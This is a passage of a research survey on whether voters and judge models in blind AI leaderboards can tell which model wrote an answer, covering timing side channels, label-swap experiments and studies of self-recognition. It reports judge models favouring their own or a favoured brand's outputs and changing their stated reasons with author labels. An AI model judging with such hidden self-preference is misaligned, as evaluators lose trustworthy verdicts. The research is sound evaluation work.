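The wait for the first word depends partly on how busy the company's servers are. It is usually longer for reasoning models, which work through a problem in preliminary text before answering. Once the answer has started, larger models tend to write more slowly because each token takes more computation. The pace can also be uneven. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) describes one cause, speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the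 large model checks them all in one step. The tokens it accepts arrive together, and generation resumes from the first one it rejects. Predictable passages therefore arrive faster than difficult ones.

### Recognising a model by its rhythm

Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, tested whether a program can identify a model from the time gaps between its tokens. They began with 16 small open models from Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, all running on the same graphics card. The average gap ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for the smallest Llama to 9.9 for the largest Gemma, and each model kept a fairly steady pace. Size explained much, but not all, of the difference. One of IBM's Granite models took 7.2 milliseconds per token, while a Llama with the same number of parameters took 4.4.

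The hardware mattered even more. On an ordinary processor, the gaps grew to between 20 and 140 milliseconds. The rhythm therefore depends on both the model and the machine, so the same model may have a different one at another provider.

Sending the text over the internet hid most of these differences. When the server was in Qatar and the receiving computer in Sweden, the delays varied so much that the average gap no longer separated the models. The team therefore calculated 36 measures of the timing and size of the data packets and trained a neural network on them. This worked for most of the 16 models, although the neural network often confused closely related ones such as Phi 3 and Phi 3.5.

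Alhazbi and colleagues then repeated the test on the websites of three companies, using three models from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and four from Mistral. They trained the network on about 50 minutes of traffic per model and scored it with a weighted F1, which combines how often the network is right when it names a model with how many of that model's samples it finds. The score was 85% on traffic from another day, 74% when they trained in Qatar and tested in Sweden, and 71% through a VPN, a service that reroutes the connection. In most of its mistakes, the network confused models from the same company.

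These scores probably overstate what timing would reveal on a voting site. The network also used packet sizes, and it may have learned to recognise a company's servers as well as its models. On Arena, all answers reach the voter through Arena's own site, which would remove some of those clues.

A person couldn't measure the gaps between tokens this precisely, because a typical screen redraws only about every 17 milliseconds. That is longer than any of the average gaps on the graphics card, so several tokens would appear at once. But people can notice the total time. At the speeds above, a 500-token answer would take the smallest Llama 1.5 seconds and the largest Gemma 5 seconds.

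Response speed could help a voter identify a model when the style reveals only the company, though speed alone would rarely be enough. If an answer reads like Claude's and arrives after a long pause, the voter might guess that it came from a version of Claude that reasons before answering.

### Slow answers in SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a ranking that takes waiting time into account. Users chat with models of their choice in an app run by Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations. The app sometimes asks them to compare two answers, one from the model they are already talking to and one from another that the app selects. It hides both names and streams the answers together. Users can decline a comparison only before any text appears, so they can't skip one because of how an answer looks. They then choose the left answer, the right answer, "both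 good" or "both bad", and the app reveals the names.

Scale AI calculates Bradley-Terry scores with added terms for differences in length, Markdown formatting and loading time. Even after controlling for length and formatting, users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. The table shows how some models' ranks changed with different adjustments. A model's rank is one more than the number of models that clearly outscore it, so several models can share a rank.

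| Model | No adjustment | Loading time only | Length only | Loading time, length and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) | 6 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

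Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking), the version that reasons before it answers, from second place to seventh. With all three adjustments it came third, so the drop to seventh probably overstates how much it gained from being slow. This is probably because long answers take longer to load, so a regression with no term for length attributes some of users' preference for long answers to loading time. Adjusting for loading time then lowers a model's score too much if the model was slow because it was reasoning.

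Ranks also make the changes look larger than they are. In the fully adjusted ranking, only 15 points separate the five models in third and fourth place, so a small change in score can move a model several places.

### A sign of quality or of authorship

Scale AI suggests that users subconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of a more thorough answer, rather than liking the wait itself. It also warns that the regression may leave out other factors that explain the pattern. Prompt difficulty could be one of them. The Thinking versions of Claude did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easy ones. If a model also takes longer on difficult prompts, its slow answers may win because the reasoning improved them.

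Neither explanation requires the user to know which model wrote the answer. The regression is also poorly suited to detecting recognition because, as with formatting, the effect of a model's usual speed is mostly included in its estimated strength. The loading-time term mainly reflects comparisons in which a model was slower or faster than normal.

A user who sees a long pause might still guess that a reasoning model wrote the answer, and trust the answer more, without knowing which model it was. Whether the user can identify the exact model matters less to an evaluator who wants votes to depend only on the content of the answers, because the pause has influenced the vote either way.

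It isn't clear that voters generally favour slow models. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) analysed Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 and found that reasoning models were less popular than other models with the same benchmark scores. Caoui attributes this to their slowness. But the Arena data contain no response times, so voters may have disliked something else about these models, such as an aspect of their writing style that the study's measures of length, formatting, readability and tone didn't capture. Showdown is better evidence on this point because it recorded waiting times, though it is also observational.

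An experiment could settle the direction of the effect by showing many people the same two answers and delaying one of them at random. To find out whether the delay reveals which model wrote an answer, the experimenter would also have to ask people which model they thought wrote each one. Neither Scale AI nor Caoui did this.

### What the conversation gives away

Showdown's users have a more direct clue than speed, because they chose the model they are chatting with and one of the two answers always comes from it. A user who has noticed this only has to decide which answer is that model's, and a random guess would be right half the time. The earlier messages in the chat also give the user recent examples of the model's style.

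Scale AI's regression includes a term for whether an answer came from the user's current model, which removes the average advantage or disadvantage of being that model. It doesn't remove differences in this effect between models, so if GPT's users were better at spotting their model than Claude's users, or more loyal to it, GPT's score would still benefit. Most users have had little practice with the comparisons. About 60% took part in three or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 account for 95% of the total. But they may know a model well from ordinary chats.

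Arena's voters don't choose the models in an ordinary battle, but they can continue the conversation after they vote and see the models' names. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, in mid-2025 Arena then picked two new models and gave both of them the winning answer as part of the conversation. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model received the previous answer from its own side of the screen. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. In such a round, the voter has just seen an answer labeled with the model's name and could notice that one of the new answers resembles it.

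In later rounds, all the Gemini models won less often than in first rounds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate fell much less from the first round to the second when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. Voters who had just chosen a Gemini answer may have recognised the next one, but LMArena instead suggests that Gemini models perform better when they continue from text by their own family. GPT models sometimes won more often and sometimes less often when the previous winner was also a GPT model. This is somewhat against recognition as a general explanation, because voters who recognise and favour the previous winner's company should also favour GPT models after a GPT win.

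Arena's rules have since become less definite, and Arena now warns in its FAQ that the earlier conversation "may not carry over" when the models change. Before a vote, however, the same two models answer every follow-up prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). A voter who is unsure which models they are can collect more samples of their writing by sending more prompts, but in LMArena's 2025 data, only about 18% of first-round conversations had more than one turn.

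The blind battles that Arena inserts into direct chats resemble Showdown's comparisons. In the version that Arena (2026) tested early in the year, users returned to their direct chat after voting, so they could compare the battle's answers with a named model's writing both before and after the vote.

In February, Arena (2026) was also testing Fast Mode, in which a "Get fast response" button may appear while both answers are loading. Pressing it swaps in faster models. The button disappears once text begins to stream, so a voter can't use it to replace a model after recognising its wording.

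Fast Mode could still affect the votes. Someone who has pressed the button can rule out the slowest models as the source of each answer. Also, if impatient users replace slow models, the remaining votes on those models will come from people who are willing to wait, who may judge the answers differently. Arena's announcement reports no results, so both effects are conjecture.

### Showing both answers at the same time

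The simplest way to hide which model is faster is to wait for both answers and then show them together. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this in a code editor extension that suggests two ways to complete the user's code, one above the other and in random order. The user accepts one with a keystroke or ignores both and keeps typing. The random order mattered because Arena found, in early data from the extension, that 82% of the accepted suggestions were the top one.

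This design makes every user wait for the slower model, and the longer the wait, the less likely users were to accept either suggestion. Chi and colleagues reduced the wait by choosing fast pairs of models more often. The probability of choosing models i and j was

P(i, j) = exp(θᵢⱼ / τ) / Σ exp(θₖₗ / τ),

where the sum runs over all possible pairs. The researchers fitted the θ values to past response times so as to minimise the expected wait, which gives fast pairs higher values. The constant τ controls how strongly the system favours them, and a large τ makes all pairs almost equally likely. Compared with choosing pairs uniformly, this cut the median wait from 1.61 seconds to 1.07. Slow pairs came up less often, but every model still received at least 2,000 votes.

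Showing the suggestions together hides which model was slower, but a long wait still suggests that at least one of them is slow. The design's effect on the votes is also unclear. Arena compared the models' scores with their typical response times and reported that people "don't necessarily prefer faster models". But users couldn't see which suggestion had been ready first, so this doesn't show how they would have reacted to a visible difference in speed. Chi and colleagues planned to study the effect of waiting separately, but their published analysis covers the type of task, the programming language and the surrounding code instead.

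They also did not ask users to guess which models had written the suggestions. None of the work on Showdown, Arena or Copilot Arena measures how often people recognise a model from its timing, so there is no estimate of how much recognition a synchronised display would prevent.

Waiting for complete answers is tolerable for a few lines of code, but less so for a long chat answer that people could already be reading. A site could instead stream both answers at the same fixed pace. Carlini and Nasr propose this as a defence against eavesdroppers, who can infer the topic of an encrypted conversation from its timing. The server sends one token at regular intervals, holds back any that are early and sends an empty message if none is ready. Carlini and Nasr's figures suggest that the harm to a streaming service can be small, although Alhazbi and colleagues assumed that disguising the timing would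 cause noticeable harm. At 80-millisecond intervals, at least 90% of the messages contained real text, and the defence delayed each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. That pace, 12.5 tokens a second, is faster than most people read.

A fixed pace would hide differences in writing speed as long as both models kept up with it, but it wouldn't hide the pause before a reasoning model's first word. To hide that pause, the site would have to hold back the faster answer until the slower model was ready to start. If one model reasoned for a minute, the voter would look at an empty screen for that minute, the kind of wait that Fast Mode lets users avoid.

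## Whether people recognise models, and whether it changes their votes

Programs can often tell which company's model wrote an answer, but there is very little evidence on whether people can. In the most direct test, described in *Are LMARENA.ai Scores Skewed by Industry Insiders?* (2025), machine-learning researcher Samuel Müller tested himself with a guessing game using Grok-2, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. He asked everyday questions, such as who the tallest basketball player is and whether to drink coffee after 1 pm. In the easy version, he saw two answers from each model and had to match them up, and he got 17 of 20 rounds right. In the hard version, he had to identify the models from one answer each, and he got 13 of 20 right. Guessing would get about 3.3 right, because there are six ways to assign three answers to three models.

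Luck alone would produce a score of 13 or more about twice in a million attempts, so Müller could clearly tell these models apart. But with only 20 rounds, his true success rate in the hard version could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. He is also one expert, who chose his own questions, compared only three models and had no control group. He had also practised on 20 easy rounds before playing the hard version.

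Müller listed the patterns he had noticed. Gemini's answers tended to be longer, and sometimes had code in JavaScript when the other two models used Python. GPT-4o's answers included a note when its knowledge was out of date. Grok-2's were more encouraging, and often included the phrase "I'm here to help". The raw text contained other signs, such as the symbols that mark headers and formulas. A site that displays formatted text would hide those symbols from voters.

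Müller suspects that employees of AI companies recognise their own models and vote for them, perhaps without meaning to. He calculates that if half of OpenAI's roughly 2,000 employees had voted once a day for a year, they would have cast more than 10% of Arena's votes at the time. This calculation is a reason to check, but not evidence that employees voted that often. There seem to be no published figures on how often they vote, or tests comparing them with casual users. Employees probably have an advantage in recognising their own model, since many of them read its answers all day. They may also know its faults better than anyone else.

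ModelGuessr's *Which AI wrote this?* describes a browser game that collects guesses on a larger scale. Players read anonymous answers and guess whether GPT, Claude, Gemini or another model wrote each one. They can add a reason for each guess, such as "verbose" or "hedges", and the site records which models players confuse. People who enjoy such a game are probably better at recognising models than the average voter, and they know to look for clues. The site runs blind comparisons in a separate mode, so a guess and a vote don't come from the same reading of an answer.

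### Telling AI from human writing

Larger studies have mostly asked an easier question, whether people can tell AI writing from human writing. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people. They couldn't reliably tell which texts came from a language model, even a small one. People who said they had more expertise were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35). This fits the idea that experts notice more, but the average participant judged only about two texts, too few to measure anyone's skill well. Accuracy also fell after about 30 judgements in a row, which suggests that voters in a long session would miss clues.

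In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) had online workers compare pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1 8B. The workers picked out the human text 50.1% of the time for rephrased Wikipedia introductions, 56.9% for news summaries and 49.9% for persuasive arguments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

People are much better at spotting AI text when it gives ordinary advice or opinions. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters marked answers by GPT-4o and GPT-5 as AI-generated far more often than they did Reddit comments. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, paired AI answers with human ones from the question-and-answer sites Reddit, Quora and Zhihu. Their 100 annotators judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of 134 comparisons.

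One likely reason for the difference is that Zhu and colleagues told the models to match the length of the human texts, and a two-sentence news summary leaves little room for a distinctive style. Arena answers are more like the advice, with plenty of room for a chatbot's usual habits. But both answers in an arena come from AI, so noticing that a text sounds like a chatbot doesn't help a voter tell Claude from GPT. The raters of the advice did flag GPT-4o as AI more often than GPT-5, which is a small hint that people perceive differences between models.

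### The blinding index

Clinical trials have a similar problem, because patients may work out whether they are taking the drug or the placebo. In 2004 Bang and colleagues proposed a blinding index to measure this:

Blinding index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all raters, including those who answer "don't know".

If 50 raters guess right, 20 guess wrong and 30 are unsure, the index is (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.30. It is 1 if everyone guesses right, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everyone guesses wrong. For the workers in the study by Zhu and colleagues, who had to guess, it comes to 0.14 for the summaries and 0.00 for both the introductions and the arguments.

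Subtracting the wrong guesses removes the effect of luck. Suppose a share r of raters know who wrote an answer, and everyone else either says "don't know" or picks one of two options at random. The lucky and unlucky guesses then cancel out, and the index equals r. An index of 0.30 therefore corresponds to the 30% recognition rate in the made-up example at the start.

With more than two options, random guesses are mostly wrong, and the index would be negative even if nobody recognised anything. One solution is to divide the number of wrong guesses by the number of wrong options:

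Adjusted index = (right − wrong / (k − 1)) / all raters,

where k is the number of options. Müller had six possible assignments in each round. Counting his rounds as if they were raters, his adjusted index is (17 − 3/5) / 20 = 0.82 for the easy version and (13 − 7/5) / 20 = 0.58 for the hard one.

An index near zero doesn't prove that the blinding worked. If half the raters recognise a model and the other half confidently mistake it for a rival, the index is zero, but every rater has a belief that could affect their vote, so it is worth recording which names the raters gave as well as how many were right.

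A high index can also be misleading. A patient who recovers may guess from the recovery that the pills were real. Similarly, a voter impressed by an answer may guess that it came from the model with the best reputation, and will often be right. In that case the voter based the guess on the verdict, so the blinding still worked.

### The same texts under different labels

Zhu and colleagues showed the same texts to three groups of workers, one with no labels, one with correct labels and one with swapped labels. *The human-authorship halo*, the study of literary passages described earlier, also used swapped labels. It collected 2,780 responses from 556 people and gave the same task to 13 language models. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by each of the 14. The table shows how often raters chose the AI-written text, in percent. The first three rows come from Zhu and colleagues.

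| Raters and texts | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, rephrased introductions | 51.2 | 35.2 | 68.4 | 33.2 |
| People, news summaries | 55.0 | 39.2 | 76.5 | 37.3 |
| People, persuasive arguments | 51.1 | 36.3 | 68.4 | 32.1 |
| People, literary passages | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 | 13.7 |
| 13 models, literary passages | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 | 34.3 |
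| 14 models, passages by 14 models | 54.5 | 39.9 | 65.7 | 25.8 |

In every row, a text did better when raters thought a person had written it. Zhu and colleagues report that correct labels raised the scores of human texts by 26% to 35%. These are relative increases. The share of workers who chose the human text rose by 15 to 16 percentage points, for example from 48.8% to 64.8% for the introductions. (For the arguments, the published shares imply a relative increase of 30% rather than the reported 26%.)

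The smaller effect for the literary passages may still overstate how much people care about human authorship itself. The human passages came from *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one story in 99 ways. The label named him, so some readers may have deferred to a published author. Labels reading just "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" had much the same effect on the language models, but the researchers didn't test those labels on people.

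Labels seem to matter less to people when they can check the answer for themselves. One exercise was to avoid the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. About 39% of people chose it under its correct label and 18% when the label credited Queneau. Each figure comes from just over 30 people, so the drop may be chance, but there is no sign that the human label helped. When models were the judges, the share rose from 29% to 64% with the same change of label. GPT-4o mini praised the faulty text it chose for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'".

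The models' explanations also changed with the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science-fiction version when it was labelled as Queneau's, and dismissed them as excessive when it was labelled as AI-written. In the second experiment, swapping the labels made the models choose the other passage in 32.5% of cases. A judge model's stated reasons are therefore poor evidence that the author label didn't affect its choice.

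### Preferring the answer that sounds like AI

One result from Zhang and colleagues seems to point the other way. They also asked annotators which answer they would rather like or endorse, and the AI answers won 60.4% of the comparisons, although they had seemed less human-like in 93.3%. So in at least 53.7% of the comparisons, the annotators preferred the answer they thought less human. The raters in *When AI Gives Advice* likewise ranked the GPT answers above the Reddit comments.

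These results are compatible with a bias against AI. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary what annotators believed about the same answer, so an answer that won 60% of the time when annotators suspected an AI wrote it might have won 70% if they hadn't. Any such bias was evidently too small to outweigh what the annotators liked about the AI answers. Annotators also answered both questions in the same interface, so one question may have influenced their answer to the other.

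The researchers also rewrote the AI answers to cut unnecessary explanation. The rewritten answers seemed more human than the human-written ones in 31.1% of comparisons, up from 6.7%, and won 67.4%, up from 60.4%. The increase in wins is within the margin of error. Even if it is real, it could have come from the changes to the text, from the changed impression of who wrote it, or from both.

### People who see the names of AI models

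All these labels contrast people with AI. Only a few experiments have shown people the names of particular models. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each use one of six GPT or Claude models for three tasks. A page introduced the model under its true name or the name of a better or worse model from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might think it was GPT-5.

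Before they started, people who expected a better model than they were getting rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a worse one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. GPT-5's quality scores for the finished work depended on which model people were really using, and not significantly on the name. Changes in people's opinion of the model tracked whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt about working with it, rather than the quality of the work.

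This is good evidence that a model's description can affect ratings, but the introductory page gave scores for reasoning, speed and creativity as well as a name. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the votes behind public rankings partly measure expectations. That goes further than their experiment supports, because a voter in a blind comparison would first have to recognise the model. Each participant also rated only one model, so none chose between two or compared names from rival companies.

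The maker's nationality had less effect in *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), in which 403 US adults debated with GPT-4o, introduced as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Before the debate, participants trusted the supposedly Chinese model's intentions and integrity less, but trusted its competence about as much. It then changed their minds just as much. So people can distrust a maker without reacting differently to what its model writes. However, participants had no past experience of good or bad answers from the invented models, and the experiment measured persuasion rather than which answers people preferred.

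*Human-AI Interaction* (2026) did use real brands. In that study, 24 students compared answers from GPT, Gemini and Claude to questions about digital circuits. They knew which model had written each answer and chose the pairs themselves. The study was meant to capture the influence of brands, but no group saw the same answers without names, so it can't separate a brand's influence from the quality of its answers. None of these experiments shows how many votes a rival's name would win or lose on an arena.

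### Judge models that see the names

There is more evidence on judge models. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote ten short blog posts, one per topic. The models then picked the best post on each topic, with the posts carrying no names, true names or one of two sets of false names. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time without names, 11% when they carried its own name and 51% when they carried Claude's. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time under its own name and 18% under Gemini's.

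The name "Claude" generally helped a post and "Gemini" hurt it, even when Gemini was the judge. Scores for coherence, informativeness and conciseness changed by at most 12 percentage points, much less than the choice of the best post. With only ten topics and three models, the exact sizes of these changes are unreliable, but swings this large are hard to explain unless the names had some effect.

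Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, object that real names mix the effect of a model's reputation with the effect of the judge thinking the text is its own. They removed the names and told each judge only that it was rating "your own selection" or one by "another language model". The ten judges rated sets of 20 story elements chosen from a fixed list, so the wording gave no clue to who had chosen them. The "your own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 on a seven-point scale, whether or not it was true. In a second test, on research proposals, the same label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

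Showing judges the true names had surprisingly little effect in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. On 200 of its medical questions, judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.24 places higher than the other judges did when names were hidden, and 1.15 places higher when names were shown. This may be partly because the measure compares each judge with its peers. If the name "Claude" moved an answer up one place in every judge's ranking, the measure wouldn't change. So names didn't make these judges favour themselves more, but a name could still have raised or lowered an answer in every judge's ranking.

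### Combining guesses, votes and names

A voting site could measure both recognition and reaction among its own visitors. After a vote, and before revealing the names, it would ask which company's model wrote each answer and accept "don't know". It should ask only a random selection of voters, because the question may prompt people to look for clues the next time. Comparing their later votes with other visitors' votes would show whether it does. The site could then calculate a blinding index for each model, and separately for employees of AI companies, daily chatbot users and newcomers.

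The site would also show stored pairs of answers to new raters in three versions: without names, with the true names and with the names swapped. Since the answers stay the same and the site picks at random who sees which version, a consistent difference in the votes must come from the names. These votes shouldn't count towards the ranking, and the site should tell participants afterwards that some of the names were false.

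Together, the two parts would give an estimate of how much recognition already affects the blind votes. Suppose that a share r of raters recognise the authors without help, and that knowing the authors raises a rater's chance of choosing answer A by an amount e. Recognition then adds r × e to A's blind win rate. Showing the true names informs the remaining raters and adds a further D = (1 − r) × e. It follows that

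Effect of recognition = r × e = D × r / (1 − r).

If r is 0.30 and showing the true names raises A's win rate by 7 percentage points, recognition was already adding 7 × 0.30 / 0.70 = 3 percentage points. A model that would win half its comparisons without recognition would then win 53% of them, a gain of about 21 rating points on Arena's scale.

This assumes that people who recognise a model react to it the same way as people who have just read its name. They may not, since someone who knows Claude's style well probably uses Claude and likes it. The site could check by measuring the effect of showing names separately for raters who had guessed the models well in earlier comparisons.

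The swapped names would help estimate the effect of mistaken guesses. If 20% of voters mistake Kimi K3 for Claude, and that belief makes them 10 percentage points more likely to choose it, its share of the votes rises by 2 percentage points.

The number of votes needed depends on the size of the effect to be detected. About 800 votes per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of one percentage point, enough to close the gap between first and second place on Arena in November 2026, would take about 39,000 votes per version. That is a lot for a university experiment, but less than half a percent of the votes behind Arena's text leaderboard.

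## Whether models recognise their own answers and those of other models

Telling a judge model which model wrote an answer can change its verdict, but in a blind comparison the judge would have to work this out from the text. Researchers have mostly tested the simplest case, self-recognition, in which a model tries to pick out its own answers.

Self-recognition tests come in two forms. In the pair form, the model sees one of its own texts next to someone else's and picks the one it wrote. In the single form, it sees one text and answers yes or no to whether it wrote it. The same model can pass one form and fail the other. For example, a model that gives its own texts a 10% chance of being its own and all other texts a 5% chance will pick correctly from every pair, but will always answer "no" in the single form. The single form requires a sensible threshold for claiming a text as well as an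 ability to distinguish the model's own texts from others.

The pair form has a different weakness. A model that picks the longer or better text as its own will score well if that is usually right, even if it can't recognise its own writing.

### The first experiments on news summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judge models favour their own answers because they recognise them. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, which also contained human-written summaries. They then gave each model both forms of the test, showing it every pair in both orders. In separate prompts, they had it choose the better summary.

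Without any special training, GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from those by people, but not from those by the GPT models. When shown one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, and it very rarely identified any summary as its own, even those it had written. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identified too many as their own.

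The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, with each model's own summary labelled. Both models then identified their own summary in more than 90% of new pairs, and the skill carried over from one news collection to the other. Across the trained and untrained versions, self-preference rose linearly with self-recognition.

### What the training shows about cause

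The linear correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The trained models might prefer their own summaries because training made those summaries better. Panickssery and colleagues found no sign of such improvement. Judges' average preference for the trained models' summaries over the originals was 0.46, where 0.5 means no difference.

Training of any kind might also change both scores, so the researchers trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to answer at random, or to always answer "1". Their scores fell on the same line, so the link between recognition and preference isn't limited to models trained in recognition.

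A common cause could still explain that result. The untrained models often chose a summary by its position rather than its content. When the order changed, GPT-3.5 reversed its preference in 58% of pairs and Llama 2 in 89%. A model that always picks the first summary scores 0.5 on both recognition and preference. Any training that weakens this habit could move both scores away from 0.5 without one causing the other.

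The results for individual pairs are also mixed. If recognition drives preference, a model should most strongly prefer the summaries it most confidently identifies as its own. On one news collection, the rank correlation between confidence and strength of preference (1 would be perfect agreement) rose from 0.41 to 0.74 when GPT-3.5 was trained on 500 articles. For Llama 2, it fell from 0.73 to 0.58.

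Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence for a causal link. They didn't check whether a model's own summary was the better one. A more direct test would be to disguise a model's text and see whether the model still favoured it.

### Recognising the author or choosing the best answer

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found that models may pass pairwise self-recognition tests by picking the better answer. The researchers asked ten models to write questions whose answers would help them recognise themselves. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose. The researchers removed answers that named a model or company, then asked each model to find its own answer among two, three or five.

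When asked which answer they had written, weaker models generally picked the stronger model's. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time, far worse than guessing. The pattern was much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred, so Claude's high score may not show recognition. On a few questions, a model did identify its own answer more than 90% of the time, often because it had used a distinctive introduction, refusal or layout.

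Length can mislead in the same way. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) found that this small model could pick out its own texts surprisingly well, partly because they were often longer. After the researchers cut all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own texts from human ones but mostly failed to tell them from those of other chatbots, which it would need to do in a pairwise comparison of AI models.

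In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on texts of about 100 and 500 words. Each model wrote a tenth of the texts. When the models chose the author from a list of all ten, they were right about 10–11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, and overall the models named a GPT or Claude model in 94% of their answers on the short texts and 97.7% on the long ones, although GPT and Claude models had written only 40% of the texts.

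In the single form, the average accuracy was 82% for short texts and 72% for long ones. Always saying "no" would have scored 90%, and the researchers treat the shortfall as a failure of self-recognition. That comparison is too strict. A model that claimed 60% of its own texts and only 20% of the others would clearly see a difference, yet it would score 78%:

Accuracy = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.78.

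The guesses from the list are stronger evidence, though they also depend on whether a model knows the names on it. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out because it believed GPT-5 had not yet been released. A model's training data mostly predate its release, so it may recognise a style without knowing which model it belongs to.

Claude Fable 5.2's results in Desai and colleagues' test show that by late 2026 this negative result no longer held for recognising which company's model wrote an answer. But a model that recognises its company's writing may not recognise its own.

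### What a model could be using

Models may recognise their own texts by familiar wording. Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama 3 8B could tell its own texts from human ones only after it had been trained as a chatbot. This may be because the training had exposed it to text in its own style.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) found that a model attributes text to itself when the style matches its usual assistant role. Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 85% to 88% that it had written its own one-sentence news summaries, and close to zero for human ones. For summaries it had written in the role of a pirate, it gave 5%, compared with 89% for those written as a librarian. It gave summaries by its raw version about the same probability as its own.

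A second possible cue is low surprise. A language model assigns a probability to each token it reads, and researchers summarise these as perplexity:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ),

where T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability of token t given the text before it. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. A model's own text should usually have a low perplexity for that model, because it chose likely tokens when writing it.

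In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) used short summaries of news articles to test how well perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, distinguishes the model's writing from a person's. For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity would pick out the model's summary over a person's 99% of the time when the calculation included the original prompt, but only 48% of the time without it, about the same as guessing. A judge model normally sees the prompt, so this cue is available to it.

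Models don't seem to rely much on perplexity when asked who wrote a text. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments, the correlation between perplexity and the model's answers was at most 0.16, and in most cases the model would have done better by following perplexity alone. G. found that Llama 3.1 70B also said it had not written famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare, even though it could predict them easily.

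A judge may favour its own answers without recognising them if it prefers text that it finds easy to predict. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chatbots read each other's answers to 20 prompts and measured how uncertain each was about the next token. Every chatbot was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey didn't measure verdicts, so their experiment doesn't show how often judges favour their own answers for this reason.

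The third possibility is that a judge favours an answer because it makes the same points, or the same mistakes, that the judge would have made. Chae and colleagues' experiment, in which models chose 20 story elements from a fixed list, provides some evidence against this. The models' choices were distinctive enough for a simple program to name the right model 51% of the time, against 10% for guessing. But when the judges rated the selections blind, they did not favour their own on average, once the researchers had adjusted for quality and for how strict each judge was. This result excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The other judges varied a lot, and models, like people, may choose story elements for different reasons than they choose facts or arguments.

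### Evidence from inside the models

Ardoin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. The classifier separated Llama 3.1 8B's summaries from human ones almost perfectly, even without the prompt. This shows that the activations contain information distinguishing the two, but not that the model uses it when it judges a text. The study also did not compare Llama's summaries with those of other models.

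Ackerman and Panickssery took cases in which Llama 3 8B had correctly identified the author, and subtracted its average activations on human texts from its average activations on its own texts. When they added the resulting pattern to the model's middle layers, the model claimed authorship essentially every time, whether it or a human had written the text. Subtracting the pattern made it deny authorship. They didn't test whether the pattern also affects which answer the model prefers.

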